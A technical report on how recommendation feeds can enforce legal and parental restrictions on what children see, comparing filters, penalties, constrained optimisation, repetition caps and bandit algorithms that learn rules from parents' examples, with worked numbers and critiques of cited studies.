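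The Australian government concluded from the trial, which covered more than 60 technologies, that age assurance was practical and achievable (Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings*). Electronic Frontiers Australia (EFA), a digital-rights group, disputed the broader claim that the technology was "private, efficient and effective", calling this an aspiration that did not hold for every method tested (EFA's *Age Assurance Technology Trial final report released*). Both can be right, because some methods reveal much less than others. A company learns less from a face scan it deletes at once than from a stored passport, while inferring age requires a service to keep analysing children's behaviour.

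Age checks also exclude some people who are old enough to use a service. In the UK, about 150,000 people aged 16 and 17 have neither a passport nor a driving licence, according to VPNLab's *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026). This matters little when the minimum age is 18, because they are too young anyway, but a great deal when it is 16. To confirm that someone is at least 16, a face-scanning service would probably need a challenge age above 18, so most 16- and 17-year-olds would have to show identification. Adults whose faces the software misjudges need a way to appeal, but Ofcom found that many services had no appeal process.

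One answer to the privacy objection is to prove that a user is over 18 without revealing anything else about her, as the European Commission's age-verification app does. A trusted issuer checks the user's identity document or another official record, then puts a digitally signed statement that she is over 18 on her phone. When a website requests proof of age, the app passes on that statement without her name or date of birth. The website can check the signature without contacting the issuer, so the issuer does not learn which sites she visits. If the app uses a fresh proof each time, two websites cannot tell by comparing records that they have the same visitor.

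Such proofs work well with a default that treats everyone as a child, because adults reveal very little and children need to prove nothing. They do not help adults who have no document. They also show only that the phone holds an adult's credential, and a 14-year-old may know the code to her mother's phone. Stronger privacy can make shared credentials harder to detect. If a service cannot link one proof to another, it cannot tell whether 50 accounts belong to 50 adults or were all verified with one adult's credential, unless the app limits how many proofs it issues.

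## Building a known restriction into the ranking algorithm

Once a service has a label for each video and an age for each account, its engineers have to express the restriction mathematically, as a constraint in the algorithm. A hard constraint applies however high a video's reward is, while a soft constraint lowers the video's score and can be outweighed by a high enough reward. Under Ofcom's Code in the UK, services should exclude primary priority content, which requires a hard constraint, but they can use either kind for priority content.

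In the feed from the earlier example, viewers finish 62% of restricted videos and 50% of permitted ones. To apply the restriction, the service uses a classifier that estimates the probability, *p*, that each video is restricted. Suppose the fasting clip has a predicted reward of 0.62 and a *p* of 0.3, while a piano lesson has a predicted reward of 0.50 and a *p* of 0. Without a constraint, the algorithm ranks the clip first.

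### Filters

A filter keeps a video in a child's feed only if its estimate is below a threshold τ:

$$p < \tau$$

With τ set at 0.2, the filter removes the fasting clip, and would do so even if the clip's predicted reward were 0.99. The filter guarantees that no video with an estimate of 0.2 or more appears, but some videos with lower estimates are in fact restricted. Even if the classifier is well calibrated, so that one in five videos scored at 0.2 is restricted, a feed full of videos scored just below 0.2 would have a violation rate of almost 20%. Ranking by engagement could push a feed toward that rate if borderline videos hold attention well.

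Engineers can choose the threshold by measuring what gets through. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, did this with data from Kuaishou, where users can flag videos they don't want. They tried thresholds on a held-out set of past records and chose the least strict one that satisfied

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R} + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

Here *n* is the number of held-out examples, $\hat{R}$ is the average share of unwanted videos in the recommendations, and α is the target. The extra terms allow for the limited sample. With 999 examples and a target of 1%, the measured share can be at most about 0.9%. With 99 examples, it has to be zero. The method, called conformal risk control, provably keeps the expected share within the target for any ranking model if future data resemble the held-out set.

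In tests on 5,657 users, the share of unwanted videos stayed at or below the target, but as the target became stricter, the lists got shorter and ranking quality fell sharply. Filling the gaps with videos the user had already watched and not flagged preserved more of the quality. The researchers had to exclude videos the user had immediately skipped on first showing, because users flagged some of those on a second showing. These replacements would not suit a children's feed, because a girl watching a fasting clip without flagging it does not show that the clip is permitted. The service would need replacements that someone had reviewed.

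The proof also covers only the average user. De Toni and colleagues used one threshold for everybody, and people who rarely flagged videos got a larger reduction than people who flagged many. A service that met a 1% target on average could still be well above 1% for some groups of children.

A legal restriction usually restricts the same category of content for every child, but children differ in what harms them. *SafeScreen* (2026), which describes a system that checks videos for safety before personalising them, argues that a video that calms one vulnerable person may disturb another with the same diagnosis. A service could set a lower threshold for a child with a history of disordered eating, but it would first have to know or infer that history.

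### Penalties

A penalty leaves the video in the running and lowers its score:

$$\text{score} = r - \lambda p$$

Here *r* is the predicted reward, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If the reward is 1 for each finished video, λ is the number of finished videos the service will give up to avoid one expected violation. The fasting clip ranks below the piano lesson only if 0.62 − 0.3λ is less than 0.50, that is, if λ exceeds 0.4.

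The required λ depends on the viewer. The table compares an average viewer with one who finishes 95% of restricted videos, assuming both finish half of the permitted ones.

| Estimate *p* | Filter at 0.2 | λ must exceed, average viewer | λ must exceed, viewer who finishes 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Stays in | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| 0.3 | Removed | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | Removed | 0.13 | 0.5 |

With λ at 1, the clip with a *p* of 0.3 drops below the piano lesson for the average viewer but stays on top for the girl who finishes nearly all such clips. A penalty therefore gives the least protection to the children most drawn to the material. Raising λ to 5 would protect her too, but it would also push down every recovery video with a *p* of 0.1.

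A penalty can also stop working when engineers change the reward. If they switch from finished videos to seconds watched, a λ of 0.4 offsets less than half a second of viewing. And if every available candidate is restricted, the penalty only changes their order.

*First, do no harm* (Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues, 2026) tests a penalty on risky films that grows with the user's vulnerability. The ranking score subtracts α × vulnerability × risk from the predicted relevance and adds a similar bonus for films that might comfort someone in a crisis. The researchers used public film ratings from MovieLens 1M, had a language model rate each film's risk to a suicidal viewer, and simulated users whose vulnerability rose from 0 to 1.

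Without the penalty, harmful films made up 9.2% of the top ten. At a vulnerability of 0.56, there were none. Ranking quality, measured by how well the order matched the users' real ratings, fell from 0.220 to 0.162, and to 0.150 at maximum vulnerability. That is a loss of between a quarter and a third, though the researchers call it slight. Part of the loss probably comes from the bonus, since comforting films filled 97% of the list. The violation rate of zero also depends on the language model's ratings, because the researchers used the same ratings to rank the films and to count the harmful ones. Users whom the system rated as not vulnerable got the ordinary list, so a service that wanted to restrict what every child sees would have to apply the full penalty to all children's accounts.

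Engineers can also apply a penalty during training, so that the model learns to avoid restricted items. *SafeCRS* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this for chatbots that recommend films. Each test conversation came with something the user needed to avoid, such as gore or material unsuitable for children. The researchers scored each film's risk with a weighted sum of parental-guide ratings, but a specific trigger such as self-harm automatically gave the film the maximum score. They first trained models on lists with the unsafe films removed, then penalized each unsafe recommendation, more heavily near the top of the list.

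| Model | Unsafe films in the top five | Films suggested by people that the model's top ten included |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no safety training | 35.1% | 13.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 21.8% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after training | 1.2% | 11.1% |

Training made the smaller model both safer and more accurate, so the loss of accuracy from enforcing safety appears only in comparison with the stronger model. About one recommendation in 80 was still unsafe. Hao and colleagues already had a database that identified the unsafe films, so they could have used it to filter them out.

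Hao and colleagues' results for video games show that a low violation rate can be misleading. One system broke the rule in only 0.17% of its recommendations, but it also found only 0.36% of the games that people had suggested. The researchers point out that a system that rarely recommends anything in the catalogue has few violations to measure.

A service could instead write the restriction as an instruction to a language model that reorders the list. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026), three models reordered YouTube videos for users with partisan viewing histories. When the instructions asked only for personalisation, two of the models raised a measure of exposure to problematic videos in the top five from 0.20 to 0.35. Adding a social goal to the instructions reduced exposure substantially with all three models, but also reduced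 personalisation somewhat. Such an instruction is a soft constraint with no λ to inspect, so an outsider can learn how strong it is only by testing it.

### Limits on the average

Instead of guessing λ, engineers can state the violation rate they will accept and let the algorithm find the λ that achieves it:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[v] \le \varepsilon$$

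Here π is the policy, the rule the system uses to choose videos; *v* is 1 if a recommendation breaks the restriction and 0 otherwise; and ε is the limit on the violation rate, for example 0.01. The service cannot observe *v* for every video, so it uses a classifier's estimate, *p*. If the estimates are half what they should be, a feed with an estimated violation rate of 1%, just within the limit, has a true rate of 2%.

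The usual solution gives λ a new name, the Lagrange multiplier, and adjusts it as results come in. *LWGR* (2026), which applies the method to a different constraint on a recommender, gives the standard update:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(C - \varepsilon)\big)$$

*C* is the measured violation rate, and η sets the size of each step. When violations exceed the limit, λ rises and restricted videos lose more of their score. When violations are below the limit, λ falls. If λ starts at zero, it rises only after the feed has shown too many restricted videos.

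A feed can meet the limit on average and still show restricted videos very unevenly. Suppose the classifier is perfect, the limit is 1%, η is 0.05, and the feed contains only restricted videos that are finished 62% of the time and permitted videos that are finished 50% of the time. Whenever λ is below 0.12, restricted videos score higher and fill the whole next batch of recommendations. λ then rises by 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495. Permitted videos fill the following batches, and λ falls by only 0.0005 each time, so it takes about 99 clean batches to get back below 0.12. The violation rate is 1%, as required, but children who open the app during the one batch in every hundred that is restricted see only restricted videos. Rewards in a real feed vary more, which would make the swings smaller.

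Violations can also cluster on particular children. If 100 children each see 100 videos, a 1% limit allows 100 violations. Each child might see one restricted video, or one child might see all 100. If one girl finishes 95% of restricted videos, replacing a permitted video with a restricted one adds 0.45 finished videos on average for her, compared with 0.12 for any other child. An algorithm that maximises reward within the limit would therefore show her all 100 restricted videos.

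This kind of limit has a long history. In *BISTRO* (Rakhlin and Sridharan, 2016), a contextual bandit could use only policies whose total violation, added up over all users, stayed within a fixed amount. To protect each child, engineers would have to apply the limit to every child separately:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[v \mid \text{child } u] \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every child } u$$

The girl could then expect one restricted video in her 100. But the service would have to set a separate multiplier for each child from little data. Even at twice the permitted rate of 1%, a child who sees 90 videos a day would see no restricted videos on about one day in six. A simpler rule is a fixed limit, such as one suspected video per child per day, which software can enforce exactly on the videos it recognises.

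The best live evidence for adjustable multipliers comes from a test at Spotify on about a million users in more than 150 countries, reported in *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems* (Moor, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026). The system builds a playlist one track at a time and must include a minimum amount from a designated group of tracks. After each choice, the multiplier λ rises if the playlist is behind its target and falls if it is ahead. The designated tracks' share of listening rose by 5.44%, compared with 3.60% for a version with fixed weights, and total listening time did not fall. Users also skipped slightly fewer tracks than with fixed weights.

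A video service could adapt this by designating permitted videos and requiring them to fill, say, 99% of the feed. Moor and colleagues proved an upper bound on how far their method can miss its target. Adapted in this way, the bound grows in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\log\frac{1}{1-q}$$

where *q* is the required share of permitted videos. The logarithm is about 2.3 when *q* is 90% and 4.6 when it is 99%. When *q* is 100% it is infinite, so the proof promises nothing for a complete ban. A larger η tightens the bound but can cost more reward. A multiplier is a reasonable way to make violent videos rare in a feed for older teenagers, but a rule that allows no fasting clips at all needs a filter.

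### Limits on whole sessions

The methods so far treat each recommendation separately, although one video can affect what a child wants to watch next. A constrained Markov decision process models the whole session. At each step the system is in a state, which includes what the user has watched so far. It chooses a video, receives a reward, and moves to a new state. The aim is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t\right] \le d$$

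where *T* is the number of videos in the session, γ is a number just below 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and *d* is the expected number of violations allowed. In principle, such a system could learn to avoid a permitted dieting video because it tends to lead to a fasting clip ten videos later.

In *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023) used this model at Kuaishou and put the resulting method into full operation. Their system maximises watch time subject to minimum levels of responses such as likes, follows and shares. None of these limits concerns harm, but limits on harmful videos would raise the same engineering problems. With several constraints, the team had to search for several multipliers at once, and each attempt required a long training run. Every video produces watch-time data, but a user may go through dozens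 without sharing one, so the watch-time signal drowned out the sharing signal. Reports of harmful videos would probably be even rarer than shares.

The Kuaishou team trained a separate policy for each secondary response and kept the main policy close to all of them. An earlier version, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (2022), used a fixed multiplier because the researchers found it hard to choose a limit. A fixed multiplier is a penalty, even if the system is called "constrained". A regulator told that a feed uses "constrained" learning should ask whether anyone set a numerical limit and whether the feed meets it.

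A model may also identify the violations. *Reward Constrained Interactive Recommendation with Natural Language Feedback* (2020) describes a recommender that learned from users' written comments to recognise suggestions that went against their wishes, and then limited the expected number of them. How well such a limit works depends on how accurately the model identifies violations.

A per-session limit can let a child see many restricted videos, even if every violation is counted correctly. A limit of 0.1 expected violations per session could allow one restricted video in every tenth session, or ten in a row in one session out of a hundred. At Kuaishou, a session ends when the user leaves the app, so a child who opens it 20 times a day could be shown an average of two restricted videos a day within the limit.

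### Bandits with budgets and revenue floors

Several bandit problems have similar names but limit something other than what can be shown. *Hierarchical Adaptive Contextual Bandits for Resource Constraint based Recommendation* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) maximises clicks when the system can make only a fixed number of recommendations. Its algorithm saves this budget for the users most likely to respond. This suits advertising, but if the budget were a number of permitted violations, the algorithm would use them on the children most likely to watch the restricted content.

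*Learning with Exposure Constraints in Recommendation Systems* (Ben-Porat and Torkan, 2023) studies creators who leave a service unless it shows their work often enough. The best policy sometimes shows users a video they like less to keep its creator. In "conservative" bandits, the total reward has to stay above a floor, for instance so that testing new advertisements does not cost too much revenue. This floor does not specify which videos a child may see.

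Balakrishnan and colleagues distinguish these problems from their own, in which the system should not choose certain options at all. They designed their algorithm, Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling, for cases where nobody can write the restriction down and the system has only examples. When the rule is known, a bandit algorithm can leave out the restricted options. Engineers can then measure regret against the best permitted choice, so obeying the rule no longer counts as a loss.

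### Limits on repetition

A feed that filters out all restricted videos may still increase a child's interest in them. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) models a service that never recommends harmful items but whose users can find them elsewhere. The service maximises the probability of a click minus λ times the probability that the user chooses something harmful.

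Chee and colleagues proved that if tastes never change, the best policy is to recommend whatever the user is most likely to click, for any value of λ. Each click on a permitted item keeps the user from looking elsewhere, so the penalty does not change which policy is best. But that policy can fail badly if people's tastes move towards what they watch. For example, watching several permitted dieting videos could make a girl more likely to search for fasting clips on another site. In a simulation based on film ratings, policies that took changing tastes into account did up to 77% better than the alternatives at combining clicks with low harm. The researchers assumed that tastes change in this way, so the simulation does not show how strong the effect is in teenagers.

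One practical response is to cap how often a theme recurs. If $g_i$ is 1 when the *i*-th video in a child's feed has the theme and 0 otherwise, the rule is

$$\sum_{i=t-W+1}^{t} g_i \le k \quad \text{for every position } t$$

If *k* is 2 and *W* is 50, at most two of any 50 consecutive videos may compare bodies, so a child who watches 300 videos sees at most 12 such videos. That is 4% of her feed, only slightly above the share of broadly similar posts that Meta found in an internal survey for teenagers who did not often feel bad about their bodies.

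Unlike a limit on the average, this cap applies to each child and to every stretch of her feed. How well it protects her depends on how the software counts videos. If it counts in separate blocks of 50 instead of a moving window, it can show two body-comparison videos at the end of one block and two more at the start of the next. If the count restarts whenever she reopens the app, frequent users get less protection. If dieting, body comparison and extreme exercise each have their own cap of two, she can still see six videos in 50 with much the same message.

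### Where in the pipeline to put the rule

| Position | What suits it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before candidate selection | Filters on single videos | A label added later misses candidate lists that the service has already drawn up |
| In the score | Penalties and multipliers | The system can choose only among the candidates it has |
| In a final pass | Caps on repetition, and a last check of labels | Too few permitted videos may remain |

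Suppose retrieval gathers 100 candidates for a girl who has watched many dieting videos, and the classifier flags 90 of them. Filtering in the final pass leaves only 10 videos for a 20-video feed. If the service removes flagged videos before retrieval, it can gather 100 permitted candidates.

Moor and colleagues had the same problem in a test on shopping data. When they adjusted the ranking after scoring the whole list, they could not raise the share of designated products very far, because the original model had rarely picked any. Making the adjustment as the system chose each item worked better. Software that builds a list one item at a time can also leave out restricted videos at every step, much as Spotify's method leaves out tracks it has already placed.

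A final pass is still useful because the service can see the whole list only at that stage. The system in *Constraint-Aware Generative Re-ranking for Multi-Objective Optimization in Advertising Feeds* (2026) considers only lists that satisfy every constraint, such as a maximum number of advertisements, and picks the one with the highest reward. In *LLMs as Orchestrators* (2026), the methods with constraints achieved 100% compliance with a set of business rules. The version without constraints scored higher on the main performance measure but broke the rules. Perfect compliance is realistic when software can check a rule exactly. Software can do this for a limit on the number of advertisements or for "no video with a *p* above 0.2", but not for "no video that promotes an eating disorder".

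The safest way to enforce a ban is to filter videos before retrieval and check again at the end, after any reordering on the user's device. The second check catches videos that moderators labelled in the meantime.

### What YouTube and TikTok say they do

YouTube announced limits on repeated video recommendations for teenagers in November 2023 and later extended them worldwide. According to YouTube's *Building content recommendations to meet the unique needs of teens and tweens*, its rules already kept minors from some videos about eating disorders, such as personal accounts of behaviour that viewers could copy. The limits apply to videos that these rules still allow minors to watch.

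YouTube does not say how many of the videos it allows or over what period it counts them, so a cap of two a day and a cap of 20 a day would both fit its description. It also reports no measured effect. Teenagers can still search for the videos, and the feed can still recommend them at least once, according to Engadget's *YouTube's new teen protections limit recommendations on potentially harmful videos*. Social Media Today noted that the categories were broad and that YouTube had yet to show how it would apply them.

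In December 2021 TikTok (2021) said it was testing ways to avoid recommending runs of videos on subjects such as extreme dieting, sadness and breakups. Two of its executives, Grover and Wang, later said that the resulting system looks for repeated themes within a set of videos eligible for recommendation. When several share a theme, it replaces some with videos about other topics. They reported more than 15 updates to these systems in a year.

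Grover and Wang also wrote that TikTok's filter for mature themes had made more than 65,000 videos about cosmetic surgery unavailable to teenagers in two months. That count does not measure what share of such videos the filter caught. The limits on repetition also apply to videos about recovery, which TikTok allows but recommends less often. Grover and Wang give no threshold for these limits and do not say whether the system counts what a viewer saw in earlier sets. If it checks each set separately, a teenager could see one sad video in every set all evening without triggering a replacement.

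Some evidence suggests that themes do persist. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that TikTok's algorithm favours mental-health content over many other topics, and described a 35-year-old woman who kept getting videos about ADHD even though she scrolled past them. Because she was an adult, her experience is weak evidence about limits for teenagers. The European Commission's preliminary finding on rabbit holes in TikTok's feed is more relevant because its examples included sadness and body image, which are close to the themes that TikTok says it disperses.

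If a researcher finds five sad videos among 50 on a 14-year-old's account, the companies have not published enough for outsiders to tell why. The system may have failed to detect some of them, it may have classified the account as an adult's, or the limit may allow five.

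## Learning a restriction from parents' examples and children's feedback

Filters and penalties need a written rule or a label for each video, and parents often have neither. The mother of the 14-year-old might object to some dieting videos but not others, and be unable to explain the difference. She could still watch a hundred clips and say whether she would allow each one. A learning algorithm can use those answers to predict which other clips she would allow.

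Balakrishnan and colleagues designed Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling for this situation. For each option, it estimates the reward the option would earn and, separately, whether the teacher would permit it.

### How the algorithm learns and chooses

In the teaching phase, the algorithm receives a context and picks an option, and the teacher says whether that choice is allowed. This repeats *N* times, and no child has to see anything. The paper uses one symbol for both "allowed" and "violates", so this report uses two. The permission *a* is 1 if the teacher allows a choice and 0 if not, and the violation *v* is 1 − *a*.

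In the live phase, the algorithm makes *T* recommendations and observes their rewards, but gets no feedback on whether they were allowed. A parent cannot approve every video, so the algorithm has to rely on what it learned from the teacher.

The algorithm chooses by Thompson sampling, a standard method of balancing exploration and exploitation. For each option it keeps a bell curve of plausible weights on the features in the context. It draws one set of weights at random from that curve and acts as if they were correct. An option with little data has a wide curve, so it sometimes draws a high value and gets tried. More data narrow the curve. Each live round has four steps:

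1. Draw reward weights for every option *k* and use them to compute a sampled reward, $\tilde r_k$.
2. Draw permission weights for every option and compute a sampled permission, $\tilde a_k$.
3. Choose the option with the highest combined score.
4. Observe the reward and update the reward estimate for that option, leaving all the permission estimates alone.

The combined score is

$$\sigma\,\tilde r_k + (1-\sigma)\,\tilde a_k$$

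where σ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets. At 0 the algorithm ignores reward, and at 1 it ignores the teacher.

Suppose a forbidden film has a sampled reward of 0.9 and a sampled permission of 0.1, while a permitted film has 0.3 and 0.8. At σ = 0.25, the forbidden film scores 0.30 and the permitted one 0.675. At σ = 0.75, they score 0.70 and 0.425, so the algorithm recommends the forbidden film. The two scores are equal at a σ of about 0.54, where 0.6σ = 0.7(1 − σ).

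This is a soft constraint. Dividing the score by σ gives the reward minus a penalty of λ = (1 − σ)/σ for each unit of estimated violation. For example, σ = 0.25 gives λ = 3, and σ = 0.75 gives λ = 1/3.

If the permission estimates were perfect, any σ below 0.5 would prevent the algorithm from choosing a forbidden option over a permitted one. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a forbidden option can lead by at most 1 on reward, and it always trails by exactly 1 on permission. At σ = 0.75, a forbidden option wins if it leads by more than one third on reward, even if the algorithm has correctly classified it as forbidden.

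### The film experiment

For their test on film ratings, Balakrishnan and colleagues used the 100 users and the 1,000 films with the most ratings in the MovieLens collection. They filled in missing ratings with predictions and assigned the users random ages based on US census figures. The rule was a table that marked each of ten genres as allowed or forbidden for each of seven age bands. A film was forbidden if any of its genres was, so a user who was not allowed horror was not allowed a horror comedy either.

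The algorithm learned from yes-or-no answers about 200 films, without access to the table, then made 50,000 recommendations from other films. The results below are averages of five runs in which it had 100,000 answers about randomly chosen user-film pairs.

| Version | Violations | Violation rate | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact filter, given the table | 0 | 0% | 0.229 |
| σ = 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.277 |
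| σ = 0.25 | 0 | 0% | 0.222 |
| σ = 0.5 | 212 | 0.4% | 0.193 |
| σ = 0.75 | 2,417 | 4.8% | 0.181 |
| σ = 1 | 27,654 | 55% | About 0.18 |

At σ = 0.25, the algorithm learned the rule well enough never to break it, and its regret was 0.007 lower than the exact filter's. The researchers emphasized this result, but it is weak evidence that learning from examples can beat a known rule. They compared the two methods at this σ ten times, with different numbers of examples and two ways of teaching, and the exact filter had lower regret in the other nine. The filter's regret also varied between 0.207 and 0.229, although it used no examples, so a difference this small could easily be chance.

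The gap at σ = 0.5 is larger, about 1,800 units of reward over 50,000 recommendations, and the 212 violations could explain at most 212 of those units. The version with the exact filter was probably slower to learn which permitted choices earned the most. If so, a better learner behind the same filter could have lower regret, and might match the regret at σ = 0.5, without any violations.

The experiment also reversed a feed's usual task of choosing items for a given user. In each round, the algorithm received a film and chose which of the 100 users to recommend it to. It could therefore avoid violations by sending horror films to adults or by rarely choosing the youngest users, whereas a real feed has to find something for whichever child opens the app. Balakrishnan and colleagues counted violations across all users, so their totals do not show how well the system served children.

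### Why random questions taught more

The researchers tried two ways of choosing what to ask the teacher. One picked users at random, and the other used Thompson sampling, treating each "yes" as a reward. The random method produced far fewer violations.

| Examples | Examples per user, on average | Random teaching, σ = 0.25 | Thompson teaching, σ = 0.25 | Random teaching, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
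| 5,000 | 50 | 258 | 572 | 646 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 31 | 232 | 202 |
| 50,000 | 500 | 7 | 349 | 200 |
| 75,000 | 750 | 6 | 180 | 266 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 542 | 212 |

Balakrishnan and colleagues called this surprising and did not explain it. The likely reason is that Thompson sampling favors choices the teacher will approve, while the aim of teaching is to find the boundary between what the teacher approves and rejects. Once the algorithm has found a few users who may watch anything, it keeps querying the teacher about them and learns little about everyone else.

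That does lasting damage in the live phase. With a single feature that always equals 1, the width of the bell curve after *n* examples is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+n}}$$

If the algorithm has asked about one user 99 times and never asked about another, the first user's curve is one tenth as wide as the second's. The permission drawn for the second user therefore varies widely and is occasionally the highest by chance. In ordinary Thompson sampling, the algorithm would try that choice, get a bad result and correct itself. Here it gets no answer about permission, so it can repeat the mistake indefinitely. This would explain why Thompson teaching still led to 489 violations with 100,000 examples at σ = 0, when reward played no part in the choice.

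The last column has a different explanation. At σ = 0.5, violations fell as the number of examples rose from 5,000 to 10,000, then stayed at around 200 or more. With more than 10,000 examples, the algorithm had probably learned the rule well, but high rewards outweighed it. Lowering σ fixed this problem, which more examples could not do.

A system can learn a restriction more accurately if it chooses its questions instead of asking at random. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025), a robot's learning system used its own uncertainty to decide which demonstrations to request, and it inferred the hidden constraint more accurately than a system that sampled at random. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) likewise describes exploration designed to reduce the error in the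 inferred constraint, and proves limits on how many samples it needs. A recommender using this approach would ask a parent about clips close to the boundary of what they allow, such as a recovery video that mentions calories, rather than about a twentieth piano lesson.

### What the regret bounds cover

Balakrishnan and colleagues proved two upper limits on regret. In simplified form, the first is

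$$R(T) \le \sigma\,G(T) + (1-\sigma)\,C\,T$$

*G*(*T*) is the known upper limit on loss for ordinary Thompson sampling. It grows more slowly than *T*, so the average loss per recommendation from learning about rewards shrinks towards zero. The other term grows in proportion to *T* and reflects the reward the system gives up each round by following the teacher instead of the audience.

The researchers interpret their result to mean that this loss disappears if the teacher's choices and the most rewarding choices are nearly the same. This follows from a step in their proof where the constant depends on the difference between the two sets of weights. The printed theorem has their sum instead, which would not shrink when the weights agree.

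The second limit measures regret against the best mixture of reward and permission, so obeying the teacher no longer counts as a loss. One of its terms grows more slowly than *T* and another more slowly than *N*. But the term in *N* adds up mistakes made while the teacher is still answering questions, and it assumes Thompson teaching, which did worse in the experiment.

Neither theorem bounds the number of violations in the live phase. The zero violations in the film results were measured on one data set, and a service using the algorithm would have no mathematical guarantee of the same result.

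### From film genres to a family's rules

The film test was easier than a video feed would be. The forbidden genres were among the ten features given to the algorithm, every film had clean labels, and the teacher never made a mistake or changed her mind. In a video feed, a fasting clip and a recovery video may have the same hashtags, setting and music. If the algorithm's features don't distinguish the two, it can't learn to tell them apart, however many examples it is given.

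Balakrishnan and colleagues' algorithm performed worse in their other experiment, which used records of patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner, with 39 features per patient. They invented a rule that no patient with both of two particular characteristics should get the drug. At σ = 0.25 with 50,000 examples, the algorithm broke the rule about 1,500 times in 20,000 decisions, or 7.5%, compared with 0.7% or less for the film recommender at the same settings. One probable cause is that a weighted sum of features cannot exactly represent a rule that applies only when two features occur together. Many judgements about videos depend on such combinations, since a thin body and a calorie count may each be harmless unless they appear in the same clip.

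No parent will answer the headline figure of 1,000 questions, but a patient one might answer 100 over a few evenings. With about 100 questions per user, the film recommender broke the rule in only 0.06% of its recommendations. A family would need to keep answering as new trends appeared, though, because the permission estimates stop updating when teaching ends.

A harder problem is whose answers to use. In *YouthCare* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2025), 11 pairs of parents and children aged 8 to 15 in China described what they wanted from a video filter. All the parents wanted to block violence and pornography, but beyond that their concerns differed. One worried mainly about gore and another about entertainment. If a service pooled answers from many families, and 60 of 100 parents allowed a clip, the estimated probability that a parent would allow it would be 0.6, which matches neither the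 60 who allowed it nor the 40 who didn't. If the service learned from each family separately, it would reproduce that family's judgement, whatever its merits. If a parent answered no to every video supporting gay teenagers, the algorithm would learn to withhold those videos, and would treat this no differently from a restriction on fasting clips.

Zhao and colleagues built a tool to settle such differences within a family. A parent or child can type keywords with weights from −2 (strongly dislike) to 2 (strongly like). Either can also label example videos as suitable or unsuitable, and the language model GPT-4o turns these examples into keywords and weights. A chatbot shows each person's list to the other, passes on their reasons and asks whether either will give way. Several of the teenagers had said they would rather not negotiate face to face, because the parents usually won.

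Ten parent-child pairs tried the tool for 30 to 60 minutes. Parents and children both rated the configuration process 4.5 out of 5 on average. Parents found it easier to give examples than to describe what they wanted, but most also said that learning from examples sometimes missed keywords. One parent found the results more accurate after using both methods. Some of the younger children could not explain their choices at all.

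The readable list is better than weights that only an engineer can inspect. If the tool infers from three rejected clips that a mother dislikes "exercise", she can see the mistake and change it to "weight loss". The study is good evidence that families can express preferences this way. But its data came from questionnaires, interviews and usage logs, and users checked only four or five videos each, so it provides very little evidence about how many unsuitable videos would get through.

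Zhao and colleagues' tool applies common guidelines, based on film ratings and official standards, alongside the family's own list. A service would need a similar division, in which the legal filter applies regardless of a parent's answers and the learned restriction can only add further restrictions.

### What later research has added

Since 2018, researchers have tried to learn restrictions from less explicit teaching. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning uses records of what experts do to infer the unstated rules they follow (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*). If a parent always skips the most popular cartoon and plays the second most popular, the algorithm can infer that something about the most popular one rules it out.

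An algorithm can infer a restriction from what a parent skips only if it knows what else she was trying to achieve. Otherwise, it can't tell whether she skipped a cartoon because it was unsuitable for her child or because it bored her. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) explains that methods of this kind assume access to the reward behind the demonstrations, while related methods need separate labels for usefulness and safety. The paper tries to avoid both requirements by learning from people whose choices reflect an unknown mixture of aims.

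Another aim is to learn a restriction without collecting bad examples. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) demonstrates its method on a simulated quadcopter and a simulated swimmer that learn to avoid collisions. A version for feeds might learn from a library of approved videos, so nobody would have to collect clips about fasting. This line of work comes mostly from robotics, and none of it has been tested on children's feeds.

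*Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) describes an algorithm that, with high probability, never exceeds its limits while it learns them. Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling lacks this guarantee, but Gangrade and Saligrama's algorithm relies on stronger assumptions. It must be given one safe action at the start, and it pulls each choice towards that action far enough to stay within the limits. For a feed, the safe action could be a playlist that people have reviewed, to which the system gradually adds other videos.

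Their other versions, which don't have a known safe action, keep the total excess over the limits to roughly the square root of the number of recommendations. If the constant were 1, the excess would be up to 100 after 10,000 recommendations and 1,000 after a million. The average excess per recommendation falls from 1% to 0.1%, but the earliest users bear most of the harm.

All of these versions also need feedback on the constraint after every choice, so someone would have to judge each video after the child had been shown it. Balakrishnan and colleagues set out to avoid this burden. The guarantee covers limits on a weighted sum. If an action is a mixture of videos, the algorithm can keep the expected share of restricted videos below a limit, but this does not ensure that every fasting clip is kept out.

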